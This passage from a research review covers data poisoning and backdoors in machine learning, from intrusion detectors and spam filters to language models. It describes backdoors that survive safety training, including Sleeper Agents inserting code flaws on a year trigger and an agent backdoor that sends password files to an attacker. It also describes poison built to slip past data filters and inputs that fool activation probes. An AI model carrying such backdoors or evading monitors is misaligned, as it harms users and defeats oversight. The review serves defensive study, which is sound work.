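User feedback most closely resembles the weekly traffic used to retrain intrusion detectors, because strangers supply new data for every update. Hillel and colleagues note that developers repeatedly retrain many models on new batches of feedback, although most research assumes that this training is finished before release. They cite OpenAI's 2025 account of an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, or too eager to please, as an example of the risks of learning from feedback, though this was an accident and involved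 no attack.

### Experiments on feedback and continued pretraining

Like someone poisoning a centroid detector, the attacker in Hillel and colleagues' test can use only what the current model already allows. A user who votes on answers can reward a false answer only if the model gives it. The researchers' prompts drew the false answer from one small model about 47% of the time and from another 68% of the time.

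When Hillel and colleagues wrote the poisoned training examples themselves, the model repeated the false claims in 93% of its answers to open questions. The same proportion of poison had no effect on open questions when they used only answers that the model had produced.

Several rounds of updates might overcome the restriction. If one update made a false answer slightly more common, the attacker could elicit and reward it more often before the next. Hillel and colleagues tested only one round of training, so they did not measure this build-up. Baumgärtner and colleagues came closer to testing it with three rounds of best-of-N training, but they planted all the poison at the start, and the later growth came from the training method.

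Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, studied continual pretraining, in which a developer updates an existing model with new text. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters on many different statements of 52 well-known facts. A chosen share of the statements was false, naming Marseille as the capital of France, for example. They then checked how often the models gave the false answer:

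| Share of false statements | False answers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | Above 55%, and about 64% at most |

These shares are much higher than an attacker could achieve in an ordinary web crawl. But the training text contained only statements of the chosen facts, so a 10% share means one in ten statements about those facts was false. An attacker might reach that share with very few pages if the subject is obscure. The results are also consistent with the idea that true statements dilute a false belief.

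The models' preferences stayed stable for long stretches of training and then switched quickly to the false answer. When all the statements were false, the shift became visible after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 100,000 tokens. In a centroid detector, by contrast, every poisoned point moves the boundary by a small, predictable amount. If language models also behave this way across separate updates, a developer who compares each new version with the last might see no warning before a preference switches.

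Churina and colleagues did not test that, because they kept the share of false statements constant within a single training run. Direct tests of gradual poisoning in language models are hard to find. A suitable experiment would give one model all its poison in a single update and another the same amount spread over many updates, with ordinary training in between. The developer would also filter each batch using the latest version of the model, which is what made Boiling Frog effective.

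*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) shows how to certify how well a learner withstands an attacker who adapts as the learner updates. The paper applies this method to a very simple reward model, which multiplies a fixed numerical representation of each answer by learned weights. This continues the kind of analysis Kloft and Laskov did for centroids, but the guarantee covers a far simpler learner than a chatbot.

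*The Like Trap* (2026) describes a staged attack on AI agents that use a recommendation system. The attacker prepares 200 posts in five stages. As an agent likes posts from the early stages, the system starts showing it posts from later stages. In a 400-round simulation, final-stage posts first filled half of the ten recommendations between rounds 179 and 248, depending on the model tested. The attack resembles Boiling Frog, but the reported results measure what the agents see and like, not changes in a language model's weights.

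### Whether poison fades

Whether small doses build up depends on how much of each dose survives until the next. A centroid detector with a fixed window of *n* points recovers fairly quickly once the attacker stops. Each clean point reduces the expected shift by a fraction 1/*n*, so about 37% of the shift remains after *n* clean points and 5% after 3*n*. Keeping every point makes a detector harder to poison, but it also makes recovery much slower, because the poison stays in the average. If such a detector has accumulated 20*n* points, it needs another 20*n* clean ones to halve the shift. Both calculations assume that the detector still accepts the clean points.

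Language models have no fixed window, so researchers have to measure how quickly poison fades. Souly and colleagues did this with the language-switching backdoor in Pythia. In one test, they trained a copy of the model from near the end of pretraining on five fully poisoned batches, then on the remaining 995 or so clean batches. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training. If that pattern continued, each further drop of the same size would take several times as much clean training as the last.

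Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Immediately after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to a phrase that only resembled the trigger. Further training quickly corrected this, but the real trigger still worked. A developer testing approximate triggers would have been less likely to discover the backdoor after this training. Souly and colleagues concluded that an attacker might benefit from poison that appears early in training.

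How fast a backdoor fades also depends on how the poison was mixed with clean data. Souly and colleagues compared three mixtures that all produced backdoors that worked almost every time, but the backdoors then weakened at different rates. One weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 further batches. Three cases are too few to explain the pattern, but they show that a backdoor's initial success rate doesn't reliably predict how long it will last.

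### Backdoors that survive later training

Most chatbots go through much more training before release than extra pretraining alone, and the evidence on whether poison survives it is mixed. All of Zhang and colleagues' pretraining attacks except the jailbreak survived, but Souly and colleagues reported that theirs did not.

Differences in the poison may explain some of this. Zhang and colleagues wrote their poisoned documents as conversations between a user and an assistant to make the attacks more effective after post-training. Souly and colleagues did not use this format, and their 250 documents contained less than half as many tokens as the smallest dose that clearly worked for Zhang and colleagues.

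The best-known study of backdoor persistence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They fine-tuned Claude models to have backdoors, then tried to remove them with safety training. One backdoor made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert security flaws when the year was 2024. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason in a hidden scratchpad. Training models not to misbehave on prompts that had provoked the bad behaviour could instead teach them to recognise the real trigger more accurately.

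Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves, so the study does not show that an outsider could have planted them. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that all the poisoning took place after pretraining and used large amounts of malicious data. They questioned whether an attacker would realistically have that access.

A developer who builds on someone else's model can still inherit this kind of backdoor. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a developer turns a poisoned model into a programming agent. The trigger, a comment in a piece of code, made the agent send a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. The simulated developer, who didn't know about the backdoor, fine-tuned the model on clean examples of programming work, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for solving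 programming problems.

The backdoor initially worked in all 100 tests. Zhan and colleagues also prepared a second version that was designed to last, without using any of the developer's training data. These are the success rates after each stage of clean training:

| Backdoor | Model size | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 billion | 8% | 7% |
| Ordinary | 7 billion | 20% | 20% |
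| Ordinary | 30 billion | 7% | 8% |
| Designed to last | 3 billion | 21% | 22% |
| Designed to last | 7 billion | 74% | 76% |
| Designed to last | 30 billion | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, but reinforcement learning had almost no further effect, possibly because the programming tasks did not contain the trigger and so the model never lost reward for responding to it. In a separate test with the trigger placed as early as possible, the success rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. The test had only 100 cases, so the increase could easily be chance, and Zhan and colleagues did not establish a cause.

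The result for the largest model differs from that in *Sleeper Agents*, where backdoors were more persistent in larger models. The comparison is imperfect, because the 30-billion-parameter model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for any one token. Hubinger and colleagues were also training their models to be safe, while the simulated developer was training its model to program better.

Zhan and colleagues identified two properties that help a backdoor survive fine-tuning. One is a strong link between the trigger and the behaviour before clean training begins. The other is that the weight changes from clean training support the backdoor, or at least don't work against it. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the version with a backdoor designed to last solved as many programming problems after training as the version with an ordinary backdoor. Neither version misbehaved in any of the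 100 tests without the trigger. The developer would therefore have seen no obvious sign that the model contained a backdoor, or of which kind it was.

Methods that keep a model from forgetting earlier tasks can also preserve a backdoor. A model trained on one task after another tends to get worse at the earlier ones, and developers often prevent this by mixing old examples into the new training data. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that such methods also made backdoors last longer, provided the model remained good at the task the attacker had targeted.

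## Filtering data and training robustly

A backdoor can remain after a model stops training on the poisoned examples, so defenders prefer to stop poisoning before or during training rather than rely on later training to remove the backdoor. In the 2000s, some researchers tried to find and discard poisoned examples, while others changed the learning method so that a small amount of poison would do less harm.

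### Voting on the training data

A single attack packet in Anagram's training traffic can keep it from detecting the same attack later. In *Casting out Demons* (2008), Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues proposed cleaning the traffic by a vote. They assumed that any particular attack would appear only in short stretches of a long recording.

Researchers cut 300 hours of traffic into three-hour slices and trained a small detector, or micro-model, on each. An attack during one slice could mislead that micro-model, but the other 99 would still flag it as abnormal. The researchers then ran all the micro-models on every packet from the next 100 hours, discarded the packets that too many micro-models flagged, and trained the final detector on the rest.

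A packet's score is the share of micro-models that label it abnormal, and the method discards the packet if the score exceeds a threshold *V*. If an attack has misled a fraction *p* of the micro-models, its score is at most 1 − *p*, so the method can discard it only if 1 − *p* is greater than *V*. With *V* at 0.35, the method cannot discard an attack that has misled at least 65% of the micro-models.

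The researchers tested the method on three hosts with Anagram and with Payl, a detector that compares the byte frequencies of packets with those of normal traffic.

| Detector | Host | Attacks detected, before and after cleaning | False positives, before and after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram | www1 | 0%, 100% | 0.07%, 0.10% |
| Anagram | www | 0%, 100% | 0.01%, 0.34% |
| Anagram | lists | 0%, 100% | 0.04%, 0.10% |
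| Payl | www1 | 0%, 76.8% | 0.84%, 6.64% |
| Payl | www | 40%, 61% | 6.02%, 10.43% |
| Payl | lists | 64.2%, 86.5% | 64.14%, 2.40% |

Cleaning the traffic with signatures of known attacks, as Anagram's designers had done, raised Anagram's detection rate to only 17–20%. However, the perfect scores come from a narrow test. Each host's test traffic contained 70 to 99 attack packets, and the attacks the researchers identified all targeted the same forum software.

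Even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms. At a rate of 0.34%, Anagram would wrongly flag about 2,200 of the 656,000 packets in one host's test traffic, which contained 70 attack packets. Cretu and colleagues suggested sending flagged packets to a closely monitored copy of the server to check whether they were attacks. One monitoring tool made a server 44 times slower, but because so few packets would need checking, the average delay would rise by only about 4% on two of the three hosts.

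The vote fails when an attack is present in most of the slices. The researchers put the same attack packet into every slice and into the traffic they were cleaning, and Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%. An attack whose bytes changed with every copy did not have this effect. When each slice contained 20 differently encoded copies of one piece of attack code, every micro-model still flagged later copies as abnormal, because on average 82% of the strings in those copies were new.

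To counter persistent attacks, Cretu and colleagues proposed that sites share models of the traffic they had rejected. An attacker might target one site constantly, but would need far more resources to do the same to every site. When the researchers poisoned one host and left the other two clean, sharing restored detection to 100%. The quick method, deleting every string that another site had rejected, raised one host's false positive rate from 0.10% to 0.24%, because traffic that is strange at one site can be normal at another. Checking the packets again avoided these errors but took 33 minutes instead of 14 seconds. A dishonest member could also cause other sites to delete legitimate traffic.

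A developer could divide a web crawl by date in the same way, but this would not isolate a source that publishes all year, such as the Pravda network. Dividing the crawl by website would work better against a single source, though not against comments scattered over thousands of sites.

### Voting on predictions

Levine and Feizi (2020) used votes differently in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. They left the poison in the training set and limited how many models it could reach.

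Their method assigns each training example to one of *k* parts using a hash, a number calculated from the example alone, so adding an example does not change where the others go. It trains a separate classifier on each part, and the classifiers vote on every new input. An attacker who adds one example therefore changes only one part and at most one vote.

Suppose 50 classifiers vote on a picture, with 30 votes for "ship" and 12 for the runner-up, "truck". One poisoned example can turn one ship vote into a truck vote, which reduces the lead of 18 by two. Nine such changes tie the vote at 21 each. If ties go to "ship", nine poisoned examples cannot change the answer, whatever they contain. In general, the number of added examples a prediction can tolerate is half the winner's lead, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties. With *k* classifiers, this number can never exceed *k*/2.

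This guarantee, called a certificate, also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, unlike a test against known attacks. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it extends to backdoors, provided that adding the trigger to an input would not fool the classifiers if they had been trained on unpoisoned data.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The number of tolerated examples in this table is the largest for which at least half of the test images were both correctly classified and certified.

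| Dataset | Training images | Parts | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Poisoned examples tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

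Splitting the data into more parts allows a larger lead in the vote but leaves each classifier with less data. Digits are so easy to learn that 20 images per classifier are enough for a useful vote. On the photographs and traffic signs, adding parts weakened the classifiers so much that both accuracy and the certificate got worse.

The method does much better if the attacker can change only labels. Each classifier can then learn general features from all the images and needs only the labels in its own part. With 1,000 parts, this version tolerated 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10 and was still 89.0% accurate.

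*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthened the certificates by reusing each example in several classifiers. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs *n* clean examples to make accurate predictions, a training set of *N* examples can tolerate only on the order of *N*/*n* poisoned ones. If that is true, training classifiers on separate parts of the data and having them vote comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as the classifiers need as few examples as possible to learn.

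This ratio is unfavourable for large language models because they need so much data. If a useful model needs 100 billion tokens, the amount Zhang and colleagues used, Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would be enough for 59 models. Even if all 59 agreed, the certificate would cover at most 29 poisoned documents, while the gibberish backdoor needed about 250. Each model would have seen less than 2% of the data, and every answer would require running all 59. A certificate for 250 documents would need at least 500 models, each trained on at most 11.8 billion tokens.

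The real protection might be greater than the certified level, which is calculated as if one poisoned document were enough to corrupt a model. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 documents were too few even in a dataset of 6 billion tokens. If the same held here, an attacker would need more than 100 documents in each of at least 30 models, or roughly 6,000 in total if the hash spread them evenly.

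Voting is also hard to use on free text, since two models rarely write the same answer. It suits reward models and judges better, because they choose between answers or give scores. A dishonest rater who can only swap labels resembles the attacker assumed in the more successful version of Levine and Feizi's defence. Averaging two poisoned judges removed most of the poisoning's effect in Tong and colleagues' experiment. This method is similar to voting and needs much less computation, but it gives no guarantee.

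### Rejecting examples that hurt accuracy

Another defence is to test how each training example affects a model's accuracy. Nelson and colleagues called this Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, and tested it on the spam filter SpamBayes. They took 20 messages for training and 50 for testing, then trained the filter once with a candidate message and once without it. They repeated this with five random samples and rejected the candidate if, on average, it caused too many extra mistakes.

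RONI caught every message from the dictionary attack and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack message reduced the number of legitimate test messages that the filter recognised by at least 6.8 on average, and no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4, so a simple threshold between these values separated the two groups. The dictionary messages were easy to catch partly because each contained tens of thousands of words, and partly because each made up almost 5% of a training set of 21 messages.

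In a larger follow-up by the Berkeley researchers, with inboxes of about 1,000 messages, RONI again caught every dictionary message. When messages from the Usenet version of the attack made up 1% of the inbox, SpamBayes recognised 47% of legitimate mail without RONI and 95% with it. However, RONI also rejected about 3% of ordinary messages.

RONI missed most of the messages in the focused attack, which blocks one expected message. If the attacker guessed 10% of the words in the target message, RONI removed 7% of the attack messages. If the attacker knew every word, RONI removed 25%, and the filter still kept 79% of the targets out of the inbox. RONI missed so many because it can measure only the damage to its test messages, and the target message has not arrived yet.

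Nelson and colleagues also tried adjusting the filter's thresholds after each training run. They reasoned that a dictionary attack raises the scores of spam and legitimate mail together, so a higher threshold might still separate them. With this change, SpamBayes no longer labelled legitimate mail as spam, but it labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when only 1% of the training messages were poisoned.

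Testing examples one at a time was already slow for spam filters. The follow-up experiments took about a hundred times as long as ordinary training. The method would be far too slow for a language model, since a web corpus contains billions of documents and each test would require another training run. Smaller trial models would need less computation but might not learn the same things from the poison.

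Even with unlimited computing power, the test would miss many attacks. If 100 documents are too few to plant a backdoor, adding one document to clean data will show no effect. The test questions would also have to contain the trigger to reveal a backdoor. Testing whole datasets instead of single documents would not have caught the poisoned preference data in the BenchDoor experiments, because that data improved benchmark scores.

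### Measures that outliers barely move

In ANTIDOTE, Rubinstein and colleagues left suspicious data in the training set but reduced its influence. The PCA traffic detector they had attacked finds the directions in which traffic varies most, as measured by the standard deviation. Because the standard deviation squares every distance from the mean, a few large bursts of junk traffic can distort the result.

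ANTIDOTE replaces the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation,

MAD = 1.486 × median of |*r*ᵢ − median(*r*)|,

where the *r*ᵢ are the measurements along a given direction. The factor 1.486 makes it agree with the standard deviation when data follows a normal distribution. Take the five measurements 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14. Their standard deviation is 1.6 and their MAD is 1.5. If an attacker changes the 14 to 100, the standard deviation jumps to 39.6, but the MAD stays at 1.5, because the median distance from the median has not changed.

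There is generally no efficient way to find the directions with the largest MAD exactly. ANTIDOTE therefore uses an existing search method that tries a grid of angles, keeps the best and repeats the search in a narrower range around it. After finding one direction, it removes the variation along that direction and looks for the next.

The alarm threshold needed a similar change. The original detector set the threshold as if the traffic left over after fitting the usual patterns followed a normal distribution. In the Abilene data, large leftovers were much more common than they would be under that distribution. ANTIDOTE fits a Laplace distribution, under which extreme values are more likely, and estimates its centre and width from medians, so poison has less influence on the threshold too.

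Rubinstein and colleagues tested PCA and ANTIDOTE against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. An attacker who knew all present and future traffic on the network raised PCA's miss rate to 38% by adding 10% extra traffic, and to more than 90% by adding about 30%. With moderate amounts of poison, PCA came close to guessing at random. ANTIDOTE let far fewer attacks through, rejected more of the poisoned training data and protected nearly all routes across the network. Without poison, its error rates were almost the same as PCA's.

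A median protects a learner only if most of the relevant data is clean. That is a reasonable assumption on a busy network link, where the attacker adds to a large volume of legitimate traffic. It fails for a backdoor with an invented trigger, because the attacker wrote most of the documents that contain the trigger. A language model that ignored unusual documents would be harder to poison, but it would also learn less about rare diseases, small languages and other subjects few people write about.

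### Worst-case limits on filtering

By the mid-2010s, researchers had many filters that stopped known attacks but knew little about how well these would work against an attacker who planned for them. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) worked out how much damage any attacker could do to a learner that removes outliers and then trains on what is left.

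They studied simple classifiers that separate two classes with a straight boundary. The defender keeps only the points in an allowed region, for example those within a certain distance of the centre of their class. The attacker knows the clean data and the defence, and adds poison amounting to a fraction *ε* of the clean data. For any classifier *θ*, consider the quantity

*U*(*θ*) = (average loss on clean data) + *ε* × (largest loss on any allowed point).

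Loss measures how badly the classifier fits a point. The second term describes the worst attack on *θ*, which puts all the poison at the allowed point that *θ* fits worst. The smallest value of *U* over all classifiers is an approximate upper limit on the loss that any attack can cause. The approximation holds only if there is enough data for training and test results to be similar, and if the filter doesn't remove important clean points.

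To find this limit, the researchers repeatedly looked for the worst allowed point and adjusted the classifier to fit it better. The points they found also formed an actual attack. When the damage from that attack was close to the limit, they knew that both were close to the worst damage possible.

The results differed greatly between datasets. On two image datasets, one of handwritten ones and sevens and one of dogs and fish, none of their attacks raised the error above 4%, even with poison equal to 30% of the clean data. The calculated limits on the error were 7% and 10%. On IMDB film reviews, poison equal to only 3% of the clean data raised the error from 12% to 23%. Steinhardt and colleagues attributed this to the reviews' very large number of word features, many of them irrelevant, which gave the attacker more ways to do harm without leaving the allowed region.

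Those figures assume a filter that knows the true centre of each class. In practice, a defender has to estimate the centres from data that includes the poison. With 30% poison, an attacker could move the estimated centres and raise the error on the digits to 40%, compared with a limit of 7% for a filter that knows the true centres. With 5% poison or less, the image datasets were still provably safe.

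### Poison that passes the filters

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed attacks to get past five common filters. Each filter discarded the most suspicious 5% of training points in each class.

| What the filter discards | How the poison passed |
|---|---|
| Points far from the centre of their class | The attacker searched only within the allowed distance |
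| Points too far along the line between the two centres | The attacker searched only within the allowed range |
| Points that a model trained on all the data fits badly | The model learned to fit a cluster of poison |
| Points outside the main directions of variation, as in PCA | A cluster pulled those directions towards itself |
| Points far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | The nearest neighbours were also poison |

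A filter that looks for isolated points works well against random errors, which tend not to resemble one another. But an attacker can place poisoned points close together so that each makes the others look normal. Koh and colleagues proved that this clustering doesn't weaken the attack for the classifiers they studied, provided the region where points are allowed is fixed. In that setting, anything an attacker can achieve with many different points is also possible with copies of just two, one in each class.

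Filters based on distance from the centre are harder to fool with a cluster, because a small amount of poison barely moves the centre. To attack these filters, the researchers used optimisation to find the most harmful points inside the allowed region. In one method, they first chose a bad classifier that still fitted the clean data fairly well, then calculated which points would make the defender learn it. Because the attacker knew in advance roughly what the defender would learn, the poison could also fit that classifier well and so avoid suspicion.

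With poison equal to 3% of the clean data, these attacks raised the error of a spam filter trained on the Enron email collection from 3% to 24%, using about 124 messages added to 4,137. On the IMDB reviews, the error rose from 12% to 29%. Koh and colleagues also tried older attacks, which did not get past the data filters. A basic version of one of their own attacks, without clustering and the other improvements, never raised the error on the Enron data above 10%.

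The limit on distance from the centre did help, because without it an attacker could have changed the classifier at will. The two filters based on neighbours and main directions added almost nothing. The handwritten digits also remained safe, as expected from the earlier bounds. The attackers knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method, which gave them a considerable advantage. Their poisoned messages were lists of word counts that might not have formed readable sentences, so a person could have noticed some of them.

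The study changed what counts as evidence that a defence works. RONI's perfect score, for instance, was achieved on messages that nobody had designed to evade it. Perdisci and colleagues had already used fake flows to expose the same problem in Polygraph.

### Filters for language-model data

Language model developers filter their training data heavily, but mostly to improve quality. These filters stop poison only if it resembles the text they were built to remove.

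Deduplication removes repeated or nearly identical documents, so it should weaken crude attacks that post the same text thousands of times. Koh and colleagues considered this defence against their two-point attack and noted that an attacker could evade it by adding a little random variation to each copy. An attacker can now use a language model to reword a claim as often as necessary. The documents in Souly and colleagues' gibberish attack already differed in everything except the trigger. Deduplication also conflicts with Carlini and colleagues' suggestion to trust only content that appears on many separate sites, unless the developer records how often each text appeared before deleting the copies.

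A perplexity filter, which removes text that another language model rates as very improbable, would probably catch the same gibberish documents. Souly and colleagues put the poison directly into the training data, so their experiment did not test this. The filter would do little against Graf and colleagues' comments in favour of one company, because they were ordinary text. A strict threshold could also remove tables, computer code and text in less common languages.

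In Graf and colleagues' test, 5.5% of pages passed Dolma 3's quality filters, which is the closest thing to a measured result for such filters. The filters reject most web pages for reasons unrelated to poisoning, so this figure doesn't measure how well they detect it. An attacker would have to reach about 18 times as many pages to make up for those filtered out.

Wan and colleagues tried filtering fine-tuning data by removing the examples that a model fitted worst, much like one of the five filters that Koh and colleagues defeated. Removing them gave moderate protection but reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary tasks.

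Screening by a language model can catch poison that simpler filters miss, such as a fluent answer that promotes a product. But Draganov and colleagues hid preferences in concise answers, and the preferences spread to other models even after such screening because they did not depend on recognisable content. As with subliminal learning from number lists, a defender may have to know which model wrote the data instead of relying on its content.

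An attacker may also target the screening model. Tong and colleagues poisoned a safety filter, which then let through most unsafe requests that contained a trigger. Steinhardt and colleagues had found a much simpler form of this weakness, in which the attacker moved the centres that their filter relied on.

An imperfect filter can still be useful. A filter that catches 99% of poisoned pages and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones would flag about 24.5 million clean pages among the 24.5 billion documents in FineWeb. If an attacker had planted 250 pages, the flagged set would contain about 99,000 clean pages for every poisoned one, too many for anyone to check by hand. But a developer could delete every flagged page and lose only 0.1% of the corpus. Two or three poisoned pages would remain, too few for the gibberish attack. The attacker would need to plant 25,000 pages to get 250 through, or find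 a way to write pages that the filter doesn't catch.

### Tracing behaviour and testing the finished model

When a model behaves strangely, its developer may want to know which training documents caused the behavior. RONI would require retraining the model without each suspected document. Influence functions instead estimate how the model's output would change if an example had slightly more or less weight in training. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, although they could search only part of the training data.

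Koh and colleagues used influence functions for the opposite purpose, to work out which poisoned points would do the most damage. The main difficulty for a defender is that tracing starts from a known bad output. It can help clean a dataset after someone has discovered a backdoor, but it doesn't reveal one that nobody has triggered.

A developer can also look for signs of a backdoor in the finished model. The contest with five poisoned Llama models showed that searching for the trigger is hard, and blocking one trigger may leave similar ones working. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic avoided the search by monitoring the model's internal activity while it answered. They gave the model pairs of contrasting statements about whether it was doing something dangerous. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the difference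 between the model's internal states for the two statements in each pair. The pairs contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour.

The probe scored above 99% at separating prompts that set off the backdoor from prompts that did not. This score is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt of the first kind ranks above one of the second, so guessing would give 50%. The score does not give the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, which a developer would need to decide whether to block an answer. MacDiarmid and colleagues had planted the backdoors themselves through fine-tuning, and cautioned that this might have made them unusually easy to detect.

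Attackers can adapt to probes as they did to data filters. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024), Luke Bailey and colleagues searched for inputs that would make a model comply with harmful requests while its internal activity still looked harmless. These inputs often reduced the detection rate to zero for probes that had caught every harmful request, and the model still complied 90% of the time. On a harder task, writing database queries, evading detection made the model perform worse.

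## What later researchers cited and what they found again

Many findings about poisoning language models resemble earlier findings about intrusion detectors, but later researchers may have reached them independently because they faced similar problems. Reference lists and shared authors are better evidence of influence than resemblance, and they suggest that a 2012 paper was an important link between the two literatures.

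### From anomaly detectors to gradients

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, showed how an attacker could calculate a damaging training example instead of designing one by hand. They cited three earlier works on poisoning: Barreno and colleagues' 2006 paper, Rubinstein and colleagues' ANTIDOTE paper, and a 2010 conference paper by Kloft and Laskov on centroid detectors. Blaine Nelson co-wrote the first two, and Pavel Laskov co-wrote the third.

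Their target, the support vector machine (SVM), separates two classes with a boundary that stays as far as possible from the training examples on either side. Only examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it affect where it lies. The attacker adds one example with a fixed label and looks for the position that does the most harm. To measure the harm, the attacker sets aside some validation examples and calculates

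*L* = Σ max(0, 1 − *y*ₖ*f*(*x*ₖ)),

where *x*ₖ is a validation example, *y*ₖ is its true class (+1 or −1), and *f* is the score from the SVM trained on the poisoned data. An example on the correct side of the boundary with a score of at least 1 in size adds nothing to *L*. A score of 0.4 on the correct side adds 0.6, and the same score on the wrong side adds 1.4.

*L* is hard to maximize because the SVM has to train again whenever the poisoned example moves, which changes *f*. But a trained SVM satisfies a known set of equations. As long as each training example keeps its role (clear of the boundary zone, on its edge, or inside it), a tiny move of the poisoned example changes the solution smoothly, and the equations give the size of the change. The attacker can therefore calculate the gradient, the direction in which *L* rises fastest. They move the example a small step that way, update the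 SVM, and repeat until *L* hardly rises. The search may stop at a local peak and miss a higher one.

Biggio and colleagues tested this on pairs of handwritten digits, such as sevens and ones, with 100 training images. In their example runs, an SVM trained with one randomly chosen mislabelled image had an error rate of 2–5%. Optimising that image raised the error rate to 15–20%. A seven labelled as a one, for instance, gradually lost the bend in its lower stroke and came to look more like a one. Results varied considerably between runs, partly because the training sets were small.

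Biggio and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the training data and chose the label of the poisoned example, which was more than some of the detector attacks had required. They acknowledged that a spammer cannot choose how users label a message. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes and the red herring attacks on Polygraph had already worked with correctly labeled examples.

Koh and colleagues report that other researchers extended the gradient method to regression, topic models, recommendation systems and neural networks. The method was slow, however. On the Enron spam data, their own gradient attack took 286 minutes to reach an error rate of 17%, while their other method, which starts by choosing a bad classifier, took 27 seconds.

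Some of the best-known attacks on language models don't optimise the poison. Souly and colleagues filled their documents with random tokens, and Rando and Tramèr added a trigger and swapped labels. Souly and colleagues mention one exception, a 2025 method by Wassim Bouaziz and colleagues that uses gradients to teach a model responses to prompts that never appear in its training data.

### Five reference lists

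The table below lists the detector papers that each of five later papers cites, by first author and year. A dash means that the later paper cites none.

| Citing paper | Barreno | Newsome | Perdisci | Nelson | Rubinstein | Cretu | Kloft and Laskov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues, 2012 | 2006, 2010 | – | – | 2008 | 2009 | – | 2010 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2017 | 2006 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
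| Steinhardt and colleagues, 2017 | 2010 | 2006 | – | – | 2009 | 2008 | – |
| Koh and colleagues, 2018 | 2010 | – | – | 2008 | 2009 | 2008 | – |
| Souly and colleagues, 2025 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Later researchers cite Barreno's papers most often, probably because they define general terms that anyone working on machine learning security can use. Newsome's and Perdisci's papers concern worm-signature generators, a much narrower subject.

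Later researchers cited the 2012 paper as a general reference for poisoning. Carlini and colleagues cite it when they introduce the term "poisoning attack", but they cite nothing by Barreno, Cretu, or Kloft and Laskov. Rando and Tramèr also cite the 2012 paper. Wan and colleagues cite attacks more like their own, including MetaPoison, which poisons image classifiers with correctly labelled pictures, and an earlier attack on language-processing models by Eric Wallace, one of their co-authors.

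The oldest poisoning paper that Souly and colleagues cite is the 2017 one by Chen and colleagues, but a reader who follows the references can still quickly reach the work on intrusion detectors. Chen's paper cites Barreno's 2006 taxonomy, and Carlini's cites the 2012 paper, which in turn cites Nelson, Rubinstein, and Kloft and Laskov.

The history also became less accurate as researchers repeated it. In 2012, Biggio and colleagues wrote that earlier work had studied poisoning only for simple anomaly detectors. But Nelson, one of those colleagues, had led the 2008 attack on the SpamBayes classifier, which the 2012 paper cites on another point. Steinhardt and colleagues later called the 2012 paper the first to study poisoning of classification algorithms, although they also cited Newsome's 2006 attacks on Polygraph. A year later, the same three researchers described Nelson's 2008 paper as one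 of the first on poisoning attacks and defences.

### What a missing citation can show

For several of the later papers in the table, it would be wrong, or at least unsafe, to conclude that the researchers had forgotten the work on intrusion detectors.

The 2017 backdoor paper is the clearest case of later work not citing earlier research. It cites neither *Polygraph* nor the 2006 and 2008 papers on misleading signature generators, although Dawn Song co-wrote all four.

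Jacob Steinhardt, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang cited Newsome but not Nelson in 2017, and Nelson but not Newsome in 2018. They are unlikely to have forgotten Newsome's paper within a year, so they probably chose the references that suited each argument. The 2018 paper discusses earlier defences at length, which would explain why it cites Nelson, who had proposed one of them.

The 2025 study by Souly and colleagues does not cite the 2012 SVM paper, but this does not mean that the whole team was unaware of it. Nicholas Carlini and Javier Rando both worked on the study, and each had cited the SVM paper before. The study's discussion of related work concentrates on backdoors in language models, and the subject has become too large to cite in full.

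Chen and colleagues credit Biggio with the attack on SVMs, but they mistakenly give the reference number of another of his papers, on biometric systems.

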